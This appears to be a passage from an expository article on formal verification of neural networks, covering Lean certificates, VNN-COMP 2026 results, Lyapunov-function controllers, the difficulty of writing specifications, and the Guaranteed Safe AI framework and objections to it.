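The gap is smaller than it may sound, because a false result would require an error in a fairly small program, or rounding that made a bound slightly too narrow in a case with almost no margin. But someone who reads "Lean-verified" will probably assume that the kernel has checked the whole result, as it has for the approximation theorems.

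Hardware designers can already close the gap for circuits. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) proves once, for all circuits, that its certificate checker is sound. For a particular multiplier, outside tools generate a Lean file containing the circuit and its certificate. If any part of the certificate is wrong, the check returns "false" and Lean proves no theorem. The proof uses native_decide, so it relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

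The same method could work for small networks. Every finite floating-point weight is a fraction, so a checker could compute the bounds exactly, in arithmetic that the kernel can check. Speed is the obstacle. When George and colleagues searched for inputs that violate a stability condition for a neural controller, the search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds, about 80,000 times as long, with TorchLean's bit-level model of Float32.

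Errors in graphics processor code that only searches for a certificate don't affect the guarantee, because the checker recomputes what the guarantee depends on. But if the trained network itself runs on a graphics processor, the guarantee applies to its actual outputs only if the graphics code agrees with the Lean graph. TorchLean tests this agreement but does not prove it.

### How far specialised verifiers reach

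Programs built only for verification handle far more than proof assistants do. The annual competition VNN-COMP runs them on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A program settles a problem by proving the property or producing an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven programs. In 2026 there were 13, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations.

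The benchmark networks range from about a hundred weights to 138 million. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because the size of the region matters at least as much. In the easiest problems for the largest network, only one pixel changes. Another benchmark tests whether an object's label stays the same when the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre. The two vision transformers share their basic design with language models, but they have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, while language models have billions. They classify only about 60% of images correctly.

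Robustness also costs accuracy, even when developers train the network to be easy to verify. A contributor to the 2026 competition trained six image classifiers in this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are four of them:

| Images and permitted change per colour value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
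| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network is more accurate but has a lower proved score. The additional timeouts could account for the whole difference in score, so the wider network may be just as robust.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition had at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample in the main track. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such errors, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

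These counts may miss some errors because, for most problems, the organisers do not know the right answer in advance and discover a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks make false proofs easier to detect, one with networks that encode logical formulas with known answers and the other with hidden violations that standard attacks rarely find. Rounding also complicates the judging, so the organisers now accept a counterexample as a refutation of other programs only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed reference run.

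The second-place program, vibecheck, strengthens the case for certificates. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. That is impressive, but testing cannot prove that the program is always right. If AI systems write verifiers faster than people can review them, a small checker that people have reviewed becomes more valuable. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for all "safe" answers as a long-term goal of the competition.

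### Networks that control machines

Proving a property over a network's whole input space is feasible when the network has few inputs, as many controllers do. The competition's oldest benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Some of the original proofs took days, and the competition now allows about two minutes for each.

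A machine's safety depends on how it responds to its controller over time, so a proof about the controller alone does not show that the machine is safe. Sasaki, in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, describes a separate competition for closed loops, which include both the controller and the machine. The usual tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every path of the system.

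Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, train a ReLU network V to be the Lyapunov function and then try to prove that it is one. Their program divides the region into pieces on which V is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. On each piece, V has its smallest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, so to check that V decreases, the program only has to bound the system's equations. If a check fails, they add the input where it failed to the training data and repeat the process.

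One example is the system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂, which is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. The first candidate Lyapunov function, a neural network with eight hidden units, divided the region into 16 pieces and failed on ten of them.

Their method lists the pieces of a network more than 150 times faster than competing programs, and they used it to prove the stability of systems that were too hard for other verifiers. They also proved that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so some valid Lyapunov networks probably have no short certificate. The program works with the system's exact equations instead of a simplified version, but measurements have to show whether those equations describe the real machine.

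### Writing down what the network should do

A verifier needs the property as a formula. For an image x with label y, robustness is easy to write:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i, score_y(x′) > score_j(x′) for every other label j.

The formula does not require y to be the right label, so a network that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign can still be proved robust on that image. Choosing ε also takes human judgement. If ε is too small, the proof covers very few images, and if it is too large, the box contains images that should have a different label.

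Verification becomes harder with language, as the safeNLP benchmark shows. One of its networks detects when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. Another network, Sentence-BERT, first turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark uses lists of 30. The developers generate variants of a sentence, compute their lists and find the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must then prove that the detector outputs "yes" for every point in the box.

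Such a proof covers infinitely many lists of numbers, though most of them probably don't correspond to any sentence. It does not cover a new wording of the question if the list for that wording lies outside the box. It also depends on Sentence-BERT but proves nothing about it. Even a perfect detector would only recognise the question, and the chatbot could still answer it falsely.

"The assistant is honest" is even harder to write as a formula. We could write a formula stating that the assistant's answers to 1,000 given questions match an answer key, but this would only test its accuracy on those questions. Honesty is a relation between what an assistant asserts and what it represents as true. To verify it, we would need to define both in terms of the network's inputs, weights and internal values, for every possible conversation. Researchers have no generally accepted definition of this kind.

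*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes network verification as the only technique it covers that can settle whether any input in a specified set changes a component's output. This is valuable for a detector of manipulated images, but a verdict that stays the same across the whole set may still be wrong.

Specification languages are getting better at expressing properties that are already mathematical. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express relations between two networks or between two runs of the same network. The new version can, and benchmarks now test, for example, whether raising an input can ever lower an output. In physics, the equations can supply the specification. George and colleagues bound how far a network's output is from satisfying the differential equation it is meant to solve.

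### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to advanced AI in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. The division of labour between solver and checker would be the same, but on a much larger scale. A powerful system could search for a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker would test the proof.

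David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its usual form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

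The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty.

Hyperlyve is a small example. The equations of motion are the world model, stability is the specification, and the program is the verifier. The three parts work together because engineers already know the equations and agree on what stability means.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most are not like this. A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a far better model of the human body than biology now has, and measurements of the body's current state. Dickson expected no strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world, and doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough.

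The framework partly answers this objection, because a world model does not have to be exact. A model for a drone could allow any wind up to 20 metres per second, and a proof would cover every such wind without anyone having to predict the weather. This works if the limits are wide enough to include what happens and narrow enough to leave some action provably safe. For a drone in a fenced area, both conditions seem achievable. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody knows how to state such limits, let alone show that they hold.

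Recent progress has mostly helped with the verifier, the third part of the framework. AI systems now write Lean proofs and competitive verifiers, so clearly stated properties are becoming easier to prove. Easier proofs let researchers try more candidate world models and specifications, but they do not resolve Dickson's objection about the world model or the specification problem in the honesty example. The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow systems, such as controllers, and for software that an AI system writes to a precise specification. It still lacks a statement for the verifier to prove about a general assistant.

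### What an expressiveness theorem adds

An expressiveness theorem can show that the kind of network engineers are looking for exists. For example, the interval universal approximation theorem guarantees that networks with accurate interval bounds exist for every continuous target, but it gives no bounds for the particular network that training has produced.

The ordinary theorem may not even guarantee that a suitable network exists. Suppose a system has a smooth Lyapunov function and some ReLU network is within ε of it everywhere. Near the rest point the function is smaller than ε, so the network may be negative there. Closeness in value also does not control the slope, which determines whether the network's output decreases along the system's paths. Yarbrough and colleagues have to check both the sign and the decrease for each network they train.

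A bound on the approximation error is more useful if somebody proves it for the network's actual weights. If a trusted function stays between 0.1 and 0.9 on a region, and the trained network is provably within 0.1 of it there, then the network's output stays between 0 and 1. One of the competition's benchmarks has this form. The task is to check whether, in each part of the input region, the output of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. If it does, engineers can analyse the formulas, with the margins added, instead of the network.

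The proof of the approximation theorem already gives such a bound, in exact arithmetic, for a network built by hand with the sigmoid construction, but a trained network needs a separate proof.
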